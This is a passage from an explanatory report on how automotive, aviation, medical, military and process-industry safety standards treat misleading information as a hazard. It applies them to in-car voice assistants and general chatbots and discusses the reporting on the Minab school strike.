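The result depends heavily on whether the target limits the risk to all users combined or to each user. A public chatbot with the same probabilities and 10 million consultations a year would cause 300 injuries annually. Reducing that to one injury in 1,000 years would require a risk reduction factor of 300,000, which is beyond even SIL 4. But a person who consults the chatbot ten times a year would face one injury in about 3,300 years, so the chatbot would already meet the same target for each such user without any safety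 function.

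## How the road vehicle standards treat a driver's mistaken belief

Car makers routinely estimate what people will do when a machine gives them wrong information. When they rate a hazard under ISO 26262, they have to judge whether the driver could still prevent the injury, which often depends on what the driver believes.

### A speedometer that reads too low

Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists the classes for each rating.

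| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | – | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
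| 4 | – | High probability | – |

A lookup table converts the three ratings into an ASIL. If none of the ratings is zero, adding them gives the same result as the table. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

Suppose a fault makes the speedometer show 50 km/h while the car is travelling at 80 km/h through a town. The driver sees a legal speed and doesn't slow down, and a pedestrian steps into the road. An engineer might rate the severity S3, because the pedestrian could easily die, and the exposure E4, because people drive through towns every day. Many drivers would notice that they were overtaking everyone else, so C2 seems reasonable for controllability. The three ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C.

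The driver's mistaken belief affects only the controllability rating. If the speedometer went blank instead, the driver would know that it had failed and could keep pace with the traffic. That might justify C1, which lowers the result to ASIL B. A cautious engineer could choose C3 on the grounds that hardly anyone would doubt a plausible reading, which raises the result to ASIL D. ISO 26262 can therefore treat a believable wrong reading as more dangerous than a missing one. Blanking the display also gives the system a safe state to enter when its speed sensors disagree.

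A wrong rating for controllability, meaning how well a driver could avoid an accident, can change the ASIL even if the other two ratings are right. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on automotive hazard analysis, found that the models often misjudged controllability.

In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), Skoglund, Warg and colleagues examine an AI model that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. The car uses this estimate to calculate the range it shows the driver and to prevent overcharging. If the estimate is too low, the battery may keep charging when it is already full, and the most severe hazard in the case study is gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment. An estimate that is too high could leave a driver stranded in a motorway lane, but the case study concentrates on the low estimate, which can cause harm without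 anyone believing it.

### How ISO 21448 traces harm to a working system

The speedometer had to break before ISO 26262 applied. ISO 21448 needs no breakdown, and it describes how a working system can lead to harm in a cause-and-effect model. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) illustrates the model with an object detector that misses too many obstacles:

1. A **triggering condition** in the driving scene activates a weakness in the system. Here it might be an unusual vehicle standing in the lane.
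2. The weakness is a **functional insufficiency**, in this case a detection rate that is too low. The detector fails to report the vehicle.
3. The car doesn't brake, which is **hazardous behaviour** at the vehicle level. The hazard is a possible collision.
4. The hazard becomes a **hazardous event** in a situation where it can do harm, such as when the stopped vehicle is directly ahead.
5. **Harm** follows if nobody gains control in time.

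The driver usually enters this model at the last step. ISO describes the failure to gain control as "a contributing factor to the occurrence of harm, but not its source".

The standard's example is a car with Level 2 automation, which steers and controls its speed on the motorway while the driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene. A camera checks whether the driver is paying attention. Both the road-sensing system and the camera have a functional insufficiency. Harm requires a condition that makes the car follow the wrong path, a driver who isn't watching, and another condition that stops the camera from detecting the inattention.

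These conditions can be related, which makes them more likely to occur together. Low sun could hide the lane markings from the road sensors and also make the driver put on sunglasses, which hide their eyes from the monitoring camera. Multiplying the separate probabilities would therefore underestimate the risk, as it would for the pharmacist who reads the chatbot's reasoning before checking a dose.

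The driver is supposed to watch the road, but the camera's failure to notice still counts as an insufficiency of the car, so the developer has to deal with it.

### Misuse that follows from overconfidence

ISO 21448 defines misuse as use that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. It notes that misuse can result from overconfidence in the system, that is, from a false belief about the car.

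Direct misuse can help cause the car's hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car fails to react to a stop sign. ISO 21448 treats this misuse as a potential triggering condition, so engineers have to consider it along with conditions such as fog. The driver's action counts as misuse even if the car has no means of preventing it.

Indirect misuse makes an accident harder to prevent or its consequences worse, but doesn't cause the car's behaviour. The standard's examples are a driver who falls asleep while a Level 2 system is steering and a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt while the car is driving itself.

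ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but not "feature abuse", which means deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The standard also excludes cyberattacks, and its definition of misuse leaves out deliberate alterations and any use intended to cause harm.

These exclusions make the driver's state of mind important. Dozing off because of too much trust in the car is indirect misuse. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to defeat the sensor that checks for hands is probably abusing the feature. But people may well do this because they believe that the car can drive itself and that the sensor is a nuisance. Their action is deliberate, but it also follows from the kind of overconfidence that the standard recognises as a cause of misuse. To exclude it, an engineer would need to show that the violation was clear to the driver as well as to the manufacturer.

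### Mode confusion and a false offer

ISO 21448 comes closest to treating a mistaken belief as a cause of danger when it discusses mode confusion. Its introduction gives the example of a driver who thinks a function is active when it is off, and states that this can lead directly to a hazard. A driver might knock a lever, turn off the steering assistance without noticing, and look down at a map. The car would then drift out of its lane because neither the driver nor the system was steering.

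The introduction also includes a table that lists possible causes of hazardous events and the standards that apply. One listed cause is incorrect or inadequate design of the interface between the car and its user, with user confusion, overload and inattentiveness as examples. The table places this cause within the scope of ISO 21448 and refers to a European statement of principles on interface design.

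This doesn't fit easily with the definition of a hazard, which requires hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level. In the lever example, the car drifts as any car would when nobody steers it. One could call the drift hazardous behaviour, or call the unclear display a gap in the specification. Either seems reasonable, since the drafters evidently meant to include mode confusion. But the example and the table are in the introduction, so they are better evidence of what the drafters intended than of what a developer must do.

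Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm analyse a case in which a car gives its driver a false message. The car is on a road beside a motorway, but its perception software wrongly places it on the motorway. The car therefore offers hands-off driving, which is suitable only for the motorway. The driver accepts, and the car follows the wrong path and hits another vehicle.

Abbaspour and colleagues rate this event S2, E2 and C2 under ISO 26262, which adds up to 6 and gives a result of QM. They add that the matter is not safety-relevant because the driver is responsible for activating the function only where it is safe. This is a version of the objection that a person's free choice breaks the causal chain, and it has the same weakness. The driver accepted the offer because the car had made it, and as they themselves point out, drivers may not know the conditions for safe activation.

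ISO 21448 gives a different result for the same event. Exposure doesn't affect the standard's first decision, and because severity and controllability are both above zero, the developer has to assess the remaining risk. As a proof of concept, Abbaspour and colleagues then derive requirements for the software. It may misjudge no more than once in ten hours whether the car is in a suitable area, and if its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start to slow down within a tenth of a second.

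The offer is a misleading output in the ordinary sense, and the accident happens only if the driver believes it. This case fits ISO 21448 because the car then steers itself along the wrong path, whereas the driver was steering in the collapsed bridge example.

### The error chain in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 describes how an error inside an AI system can lead to dangerous behaviour by the car. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes the chain of events from the specification. An AI triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, which results in an AI error. The error can then spread from one component through the rest of the AI system and affect how the vehicle behaves. For example, the root cause might be too few snow-covered stop signs in the training images. When the car meets such a sign, the model misses it, the car's record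 of nearby objects doesn't include it, and the car doesn't stop.

In their safety analysis, developers have to identify these errors, faults and insufficiencies, which can be difficult even with driving data. Priyadershi and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, tested a driving model on 1,996 real clips with seven kinds of disturbance, such as rain and excess brightness. SHAP, a popular method for ranking inputs by their contribution to an output, placed the actual cause of one failure eighth. A causal model, which represents what affects what, found a path to the car's trajectory from only three of the seven disturbances, although a simple comparison with undisturbed clips showed that all seven had an effect. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that they read the specification's causal requirements strictly and that other readings would be less demanding.

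ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't determine which AI errors are dangerous, because it leaves hazard analysis to the other standards. ISO (2024) intends its guidance for AI that developers can foreseeably assign safety requirements to. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the specification for assuming that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. It argues that this hasn't been done for Level 3 systems, which drive but need a person ready to take over. The gap is wider for an AI component that communicates with the driver, because the vehicle-level analysis may not mention it.

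### Wrong advice about a warning light

Suppose a car's red brake warning light comes on because brake fluid is leaking. The driver asks the voice assistant, which uses a language model, whether it is safe to drive home. The assistant replies that the light only means the brake pads will need replacing at the next service. The driver drives on, and the brakes fail on a long descent.

Under ISO 26262, the reason the answer was wrong matters. If a software fault had sent the assistant the code for a different light, an engineer could rate the event much like the false speedometer reading. The severity would be S3, and the exposure perhaps E1, because red brake warnings are rare. Controllability is C3 if the engineer thinks a reassured driver will not stop, which gives ASIL A. If the engineer thinks the red light will still worry most drivers, C2 is more appropriate and the result is QM. The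 rating depends on whether drivers believe the light or the voice. The experiments on automation bias suggest that many would believe the voice, but none tested this choice.

More likely, nothing has broken and the model has composed a wrong answer. One could still call this a malfunction, since the assistant is supposed to answer correctly. ISO 21448 acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but it includes them in its own scope because they need different measures.

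The wrong answer fits the first part of the ISO 21448 model. The triggering condition is the way the driver phrased the question, and the functional insufficiency is the assistant's tendency to give plausible but wrong answers. But the next step is hazardous behaviour by the vehicle, and the assistant didn't cause any. The leak disabled the brakes, and the driver decided to keep going. ISO 21448 is also meant for functions that use complex sensors and processing algorithms to interpret their surroundings, and a program that answers questions from a manual doesn't fit that description well. The best argument for including the assistant is that it is part of the car's interface and confused its user. A car maker could reasonably accept that argument, but an assessor would find it hard to insist on it.

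The case is much stronger if the driver asks about a different light. Suppose a green steering wheel symbol means that the car is helping to steer and the driver must keep hold of the wheel, but the assistant says it means hands-off driving is available. The driver lets go and looks away, which is foreseeable indirect misuse. If the sensors then misread the lane, the car follows the wrong path and nobody corrects it. This closely resembles the standard's example of the inattentive driver, except that the assistant encouraged the misuse rather than just failing to detect it, as the monitoring camera did.

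ISO 21448 therefore covers wrong advice about driver assistance much better than wrong advice about brakes. Yet the same model could make both errors for the same reason, and the driver would be no more likely to notice one than the other.

ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't close this gap. The assistant uses an AI model, so it meets the specification's definition of an AI system, and the wrong answer can be described as an AI error. But if the vehicle-level analysis has not linked the brake advice to a hazard, the assistant has no safety requirement to violate. If the language model runs on a remote server, the specification covers the vehicle's interactions with it that can affect the vehicle's safety, but not the model's development (ISO, 2024). Developers may still use the specification as a reference where no more suitable guidance exists.

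Preventing the wrong brake advice looks easier than classifying it. Skoglund and colleagues describe a common safety pattern in which a simple monitor without AI limits what a complex component can do. In their battery example, the monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the AI's estimate. A similar monitor could block the language model's answer when a red warning is active and have the car read out the relevant instruction from the manual instead. This is far more practical than checking everything a general chatbot might be asked, because a car has a limited number of warning lights.

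Such a monitor would be an ordinary safety function, and engineers could develop it to an ASIL. It would miss some cases, though. A driver might describe a soft brake pedal before any warning light came on, and the monitor would have nothing to react to. Skoglund and colleagues note more generally that if a monitor cannot handle every way the complex component might fail, that component must still meet some safety requirements of its own.

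### Research on in-car assistants

Voice assistants of this kind are already on the market. *DriveSafe* (2026), which classifies the risks of language models that assist drivers, lists Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Renault, General Motors and Volkswagen among the companies that have introduced them or are working on them.

Conversational assistants may also make driving safer. In *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), drivers who talked to an assistant based on ChatGPT kept steadier control of the car than drivers in the two comparison conditions. The researchers had expected the conversation to distract the drivers. Some drivers also asked about the rules of the road, including the penalty for running a red light, so an assistant built for companionship or convenience can easily end up giving advice about driving.

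BMW has studied whether such advice is correct. Giebisch, Friedl and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Factual Benchmarking for In-Car Conversational Systems using Large Language Models*, examined CarExpert, a BMW system that uses the owner's manual to answer questions. Experts judged whether each of 103 CarExpert answers agreed with the passages it had retrieved and whether it addressed the question. The researchers then tested how well other language models could make the same judgements. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 matched the experts on 92% of the answers for agreement with the passages and 90% for relevance.

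This evaluation is useful for finding errors during development but too imprecise to show that an assistant is safe. An evaluator that disagrees with the experts on about 8 answers in 103 cannot distinguish an assistant that is wrong once in 100 answers from one that is wrong once in 1,000. An answer can also agree with the retrieved passage and still be dangerous, for example if the assistant looked up the page on worn brake pads instead of the page on leaking fluid and summarised it faithfully. The separate relevance check might catch this, but it doesn't distinguish an error about brakes from one about the cup holders.

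*DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) compared tools that search for questions a car-manual assistant answers without a necessary warning. The best tool, Exida, achieved a failure rate of 57%. The tools were designed to find difficult questions, and a language model decided whether a warning was missing, so this figure doesn't measure how often ordinary drivers would miss a warning. It does show that omissions are easy to find if someone looks for them. An engineer who wanted to treat the assistant as a source of hazards could start from these tests and estimate how often drivers ask similar questions.

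### The next editions

All three documents are under revision. The third edition of ISO 26262 is a working draft, and the comment period on its vocabulary closed on 3 March 2026. According to ISO, the new edition still addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. ISO registered work on the second edition of ISO 21448 on 14 October 2025, and its scope still concerns hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. Neither scope mentions conversational assistants, although the detailed clauses could still change.

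ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. In March it abandoned a proposal for a second part of that specification, and it has since begun the ISO 8800 series of full standards. The planned second part of the new series will set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts can add detail for particular AI methods and applications. A later part could therefore cover language models, but only within the series' vehicle-level scope.

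A smaller project may deal with the question sooner. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives 2 June 2026 as the start date for a technical report. If that report included a worked example of a voice assistant, car makers would have a model to follow, though not a requirement.

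## Fields that already treat misleading information as a hazard

Aviation, medicine, the military and the process industries all analyse wrong information as a cause of injury, and aviation also limits how often it may occur. Safety engineering can therefore deal with information as well as machinery, although a car's voice assistant is hard to fit into the vehicle standards because they address hazards in what the car does.

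### Satellite navigation

An airliner descending through cloud can follow a path to the runway calculated from satellite signals. Ordinary GPS is not dependable enough for this, so several regions run systems that improve it, such as the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) in North America. Ground stations at surveyed positions measure the errors in the signals, and the system broadcasts corrections along with limits on the error that could remain.

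The aircraft's receiver can't measure its true error, since it could then subtract it. Instead, it uses the broadcast limits to calculate a protection level, a distance that the error should almost never exceed. The receiver withdraws the guidance if the protection level is larger than the alert limit, which is the largest error the approach can tolerate. The vertical alert limit is typically 35 metres for approaches that take an aircraft down to 200 feet before the pilot must see the runway.

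Hazardously misleading information is a position error larger than the protection level, with no timely warning. With an alert limit of 35 metres, there are four possibilities:

| True error | Protection level | Guidance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 20 m | Shown | Safe |
| 5 m | 40 m | Withdrawn | Safe, though the position was good |
| 25 m | 20 m | Shown | Misleading, but within the alert limit |
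| 60 m | 20 m | Shown | Misleading and beyond the alert limit |

The WAAS definition covers the last two rows, but some engineers use "hazardously" only for the last one. The time to alert is the longest that bad information may stay in use before the pilot gets a warning. It is about six seconds for these approaches.

The integrity requirement limits the probability of a misleading position to about 1 in 10 million per approach. If each approach lasts 150 seconds, this is roughly one event in 47.5 years of continuous approaches, according to GPS World. Engineers can check ordinary accuracy, usually stated as a 95% limit, with hundreds or thousands of measurements. They can't check integrity that way, so they rely on theory and on threat models, which describe the events that could mislead a receiver. The developers of WAAS came to see threat models as the most important part of the work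 and the part they had most lacked at the start.

One such event is a disturbance in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere, which delays the signals. This can create a hazard even when every satellite and receiver is working as designed. According to *Revised SBAS safety assessment guidance related to anomalous ionospheric conditions*, from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, the system must meet its integrity requirement "anytime and anywhere in the service area", not just on average.

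The integrity requirement limits only position errors that arrive without a warning, so the system can meet it by withdrawing guidance whenever its position estimate is too uncertain. Too many withdrawals would make the system useless, so a report by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists a separate requirement for false alerts. A chatbot developer could similarly set one target for confident wrong answers and another for needless refusals.

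### Why a wrong display is worse than a blank one

An attitude display shows whether an aircraft's nose is up or down and whether its wings are level. Pilots in cloud depend on it, because their sense of balance is unreliable without a horizon. Large aircraft have a primary display for each pilot and a standby. In FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014), guidance for approving electronic displays, the example ratings include these:

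| Failure | Severity | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both primary displays lost, standby working | Major to hazardous | Remote to extremely remote |
| Wrong attitude on one primary display | Hazardous | Extremely remote |
| Wrong attitude on both primary displays | Catastrophic | Extremely improbable |
| Wrong attitude on one primary display, standby lost or wrong | Catastrophic | Extremely improbable |
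| All displays lost, including the standby | Catastrophic | Extremely improbable |

By convention, "extremely remote" means no more than about once in 10 million flight hours, and "extremely improbable" means no more than about once in a billion. The permitted rate for two wrong primary displays is therefore about a hundred times lower than for two blank ones.

When both primary displays go blank, the pilots know at once and turn to the standby. When both show the same wrong attitude, only the standby disagrees, and the pilots may decide that it has failed. If one primary display is wrong and the standby has failed, the two primary displays disagree and nobody can tell which is right. *Degraded Flight Instrument Display*, a guide for pilots, similarly treats a failed screen as one of the simplest problems, because the picture normally moves to a neighbouring screen. It treats unreliable airspeed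 or altitude data as more dangerous and sometimes harder to detect.

The ratings for engine displays follow the same pattern. Losing the required readings for more than one engine is rated hazardous, but misleading readings are rated catastrophic. If the displays overstate engine power during take-off, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway or hit an obstacle. The FAA has debated that rating many times and kept it. A wrong reading isn't always rated worse than a lost one. For vertical speed, losing all displays and showing both pilots a wrong reading are both rated major.

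The closest match to a language model's output is a misleading procedure, where procedures are the written instructions that a display gives the crew. Its severity rating ranges from major to catastrophic, depending on the procedure and the situation. A checklist that left out a step for restarting an engine would be far worse than one that left out a step for cabin lighting. The severity of a chatbot's misleading output also depends on its content and the situation, but an aircraft has a fixed set of procedures, which engineers can rate one at a time.

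When an aircraft display system detects bad data, it should remove the data or put an X through the display so that the crew can't use it. The FAA also recommends checking whether data are in range, valid and up to date. The processor that produced a wrong value should not be the one that flags it, and the FAA warns that a second processor of the same type may fail in the same way. Developers have the same problem when they ask a language model to check its own answer or have another copy of the model check it.

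All these ratings are examples, and each manufacturer has to agree its own ratings with the FAA. They also concern displays that have failed, so the attitude table alone wouldn't cover a working program that writes a wrong sentence. The ionosphere example is better evidence that aviation can deal with misleading output from a system that works as designed.

### From a wrong test result to an injured patient

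A laboratory blood test has no contact with the patient after the nurse has taken the sample, so almost all of its danger comes from what people believe about the result. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, covers such tests. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, without specifying a cause, and its examples of hazards include diagnostic information.

Suppose a laboratory analyser has drifted out of calibration. The analysis would follow the error from the machine to the patient:

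1. The analyser reports a potassium level of 4.0 millimoles per litre, which is normal. The true level is 7.0, which can stop the heart.
2. The laboratory's quality checks miss the error, and staff send the result to the doctor.
3. The doctor believes the result and doesn't treat the patient, who is now in a hazardous situation.
4. The patient's heart rhythm fails, which is the harm.

Guidance in ISO 14971 splits the probability of harm into the probability that the hazardous situation arises and the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose the analyser makes this error once in 100,000 tests, the laboratory misses one error in five, and the doctor relies on half of the wrong results that get through. The hazardous situation then arises once in a million tests. If it harms one patient in ten, the overall probability of harm is 1 in 10 million per test.

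The doctor's decision is one more probability in this calculation. A manufacturer can't leave the wrong result out of the analysis just because the doctor freely chose to believe it. The manufacturer can assume that the doctor will notice some errors, but it needs a reason to expect this, for example that the patient's heart tracing would look abnormal.

A missing result can also do harm by delaying treatment, but the doctor knows it is missing and can order the test again. A plausible wrong result gives the doctor no reason to repeat the test.

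### What the FDA asks of software that gives advice

US law treats some software that advises clinicians as a medical device and exempts the rest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains where it draws the line in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from a law firm, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. The FDA (2026) then issued the current version on 29 January. To escape device regulation, software must meet four criteria:

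1. It doesn't process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

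The fourth criterion is about misleading output. The FDA bases its interpretation partly on automation bias, which can lead people to follow bad advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them (errors of omission). The FDA thinks time pressure makes this bias worse. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from data such as smoking history and blood pressure may therefore escape regulation, but the same program is still a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

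Software that advises patients or their carers also meets the definition of a device, even if a program with the same function for doctors would be exempt. The stricter rule therefore applies to software for the people least able to check its advice. However, under the January guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements for a program that gives a doctor only one recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria.

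Under this approach, a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation may still not do so, or may review it badly, as some doctors did in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues. The FDA accepts that some developers may need usability tests to show that their software meets the fourth criterion. Such tests should count how often doctors reject wrong advice, because showing that doctors can find the sources would prove much less.

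A general chatbot may fall outside the guidance, because the criteria depend on what the maker intends the software to do, and OpenAI's terms rule out medical use. A company that markets its chatbot for health questions would find it harder to rely on such a term, but the man who ate bromide seems to have been using a general product.

### How the NHS treats the same advice

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two clinical safety standards for health software, and neither exempts software on the grounds that a clinician can check its output. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organisation that deploys the software. Both organisations must keep a hazard log, write a safety case and appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer. The standards count psychological trauma as harm, whereas the wording of IEC 61508 leaves unclear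 whether it counts.

AI advice goes through the same process as any other health software. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into notes, calls for both standards. Suppose a scribe records that a patient has no penicillin allergy when the patient said they had one. The GP approves the note, another doctor later prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. A manufacturer would list the wrong note as a hazard and could list the GP's review as a control.

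The hospital or surgery has to judge how well that control works locally. A GP who checks each note while the patient is in the room will probably catch more errors than one who approves thirty at the end of the day. The FDA's fourth criterion treats the chance to review advice as a reason to leave software unregulated, but the NHS standards include the review in the hazard analysis and require somebody to justify trusting it. The NHS approach fits the evidence on automation bias better, although it creates much more work for small suppliers.

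### Military software that only informs

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, classifies software by how much control it has, because the probability that a software function will fail is difficult to estimate and historical data on other programs don't help much. Engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with one of five software control categories to determine how thoroughly they must analyse and test the software.

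Category 1 is software that controls hardware by itself, and category 5 has no effect on safety. The three categories between them all include software that only informs people:

| Category | Software that informs | Work required if an accident would be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 2, semi-autonomous | Displays information that requires the operator to take a predetermined action immediately | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety tests |
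| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Generates safety-critical information for critical decisions, backed by several independent safeguards | The same, without the code analysis |
| 4, influential | Generates safety-related information for decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety tests |

For catastrophic accidents, category 2 requires the same work as category 1, so a display that tells an operator to shut a valve at once gets the same scrutiny as software that shuts the valve itself. No other rule in these fields more clearly contradicts the idea that software is harmless when a person stands between it and the hazard.

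The categories fit bad advice less well when the advice itself creates the danger. Category 2 covers cases where something is already going wrong and the operator has to respond. The man who ate bromide was in no danger until he followed ChatGPT's answer, and he could have avoided the poisoning by doing nothing. A literal reading therefore puts the answer in category 4, which has the lightest requirements of the three. In the FDA's terms, the military categories set stricter requirements for errors of omission than for errors of commission.

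*MIL-STD-882E* also discourages reliance on disclaimers. If an accident could be catastrophic or critical, developers should avoid using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment as the only way to reduce the risk. They cannot record a hazard as eliminated because they have added warnings or training.

The standard dates from 2012, and the latest listed edition is the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). A safety supplement of May 2026, the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still cites 882E. In 2024, a working group was reviewing gaps in the standard, aiming to produce an edition called 882F.

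### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the opening day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the blasts killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry when that article appeared on 23 October, so most of what follows comes from unnamed officials.

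Several accounts point to outdated data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report, describes a probable intelligence error on the target list. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US reporting, cites US officials as saying that the military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier, but satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. According to the officials, analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Air Force Times, citing a Reuters investigation, notes that the school also had its own website.

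The dispute is about the role of Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a decision-support program that the Pentagon used to identify top-priority targets. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Torpey recounts that officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that overreliance on the system was among a series of preventable failures.

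In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that other officials thought the cause was probably ordinary human error and unlikely to be new technology. It added that Claude, the Anthropic language model that worked with Maven, did not directly create targets. The headline of Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes a similar judgement to its sources. Semafor also notes that reviewers working from old information were unlikely to question the target unless they compared recent satellite photos with earlier ones. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision.

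These accounts conflict less than they appear to. A person may well have made the final decision based on misleading information, and that information may have been in the database before any AI processed it. If so, Maven passed on an existing error. The published accounts don't show whether the officers would have caught that error without Maven, perhaps by spending longer on each target.

They do suggest that nobody had clear responsibility for catching it. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials cited in 凤凰网's summary. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. A hazard analysis is supposed to expose this kind of mismatch before anyone relies on the system. It would have listed "target data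 out of date" as a hazard and made somebody responsible for checking for it, much as the FAA recommends checks for stale data on a flight display.

Category 3 in 882E assumes several independent safeguards. Analysts, planners and commanders may all review the output of a system for choosing targets, but their reviews aren't independent if they all consult the same outdated database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, names the analyst's missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

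### How much credit an operator gets for answering an alarm

Chemical plants rely on people to respond to information every day, and their engineers limit how much safety they may claim from those responses. Suppose the level controller on a fuel tank fails once every ten years, and the tank would overflow each time without another safeguard. The company will accept one overflow every 20,000 years, so it has to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000. One safeguard is an alarm that signals the operator to stop the pump.

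Engineers commonly credit the operator's response with reducing the risk by a factor of 10 at most, which assumes that it fails at least one time in ten. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, sets the same limit for protection that runs through a plant's ordinary control system, as most alarms do. The risk must still be reduced by a factor of 200, so the tank also needs an automatic shut-off at SIL 2. Without the operator's response, the shut-off would have to meet SIL 3.

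The credit applies only if the alarm is clear, the operator has enough time to respond, and the correct response has been written down and taught to the operator. The alarm must also be independent of whatever has failed. In 2005, a gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England. The display showed a steady level, and the alarms that depended on the gauge didn't sound. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed. The tank overflowed, and the explosion injured more than 40 people.

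The earlier calculation for a hospital chatbot assumed that a pharmacist would miss 10% of mistakes, which is the most credit a plant engineer would normally give for a human check. If the pharmacist had no set procedure or relied on the same chatbot, a plant engineer would give no credit. The predicted number of injuries would then be 3 a year, and the program that blocks wrong doses would have to meet SIL 3.

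### Four conditions, and a chatbot that meets few of them

These fields can manage misleading information largely because, in most cases, the task is narrow, somebody can establish the truth, the user is trained, and there is a defined response when the information is bad or missing.

| | Narrow task | Known truth | Trained user | Defined response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite approach | One aircraft's position | Surveyed ground stations | Pilot | Abandon the approach |
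| Attitude display | Pitch and roll | Independent sensors | Pilot | Use the standby |
| Blood test | One substance | Reference samples | Laboratory staff and doctor | Repeat the test |
| Tank alarm | One level | Calibrated instruments | Plant operator | Stop the pump |

A general chatbot fails the first condition most clearly. WAAS engineers could list the events that might mislead a receiver, though it took them a long time. No comparable list exists for a program that answers questions about bromide, tenancy law and engine oil. Developers can still pick out dangerous topics, such as medicine doses or mixing cleaning products, and analyse each as a separate product. But this would miss unexpected dangers, such as salt substitutes, which few people would have listed before 2025.

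The second condition holds for some questions. A pharmacist can look up the maximum dose of a painkiller, and a developer can test thousands of answers against a reference. But whether an answer misleads can depend on a purpose the user never mentions, since bromide may be suitable for cleaning but not for eating. Some questions, such as whether to leave a marriage, may have no agreed answer to test against. It also isn't enough for the correct information to exist. At Minab, an analyst had recorded the change of use seven years before the strike.

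General chatbots don't meet the third condition, because anyone can use them, but their answers can still be hazards. ISO 14971 applies to home glucose meters, which also have untrained users. The makers of these meters can't assume that users will notice a strange reading as a laboratory technician would. Training affects how much an engineer can rely on users to catch errors, and a chatbot developer should rely on them very little.

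The fourth condition is harder to judge. Airlines train pilots who lose satellite guidance to climb away and try again, but someone whose chatbot declines to answer may search elsewhere, guess or ask another chatbot. For some urgent questions, the chatbot can offer a reasonable equivalent, such as the number of a poison helpline. This works only if the chatbot detects the emergency and the user calls.

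The same language model can meet or fail these conditions depending on where people use it. In a hospital, a developer could restrict it to questions about medicines, check each dose against the hospital's reference, train the nurses and send uncertain cases to a pharmacist. An engineer could analyse that product in much the same way as a laboratory test. A parent who asks the same model about the same medicine at home would have only one of these safeguards, the dose check, and only if the developer had built it in.

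## What the functional safety documents written for AI cover

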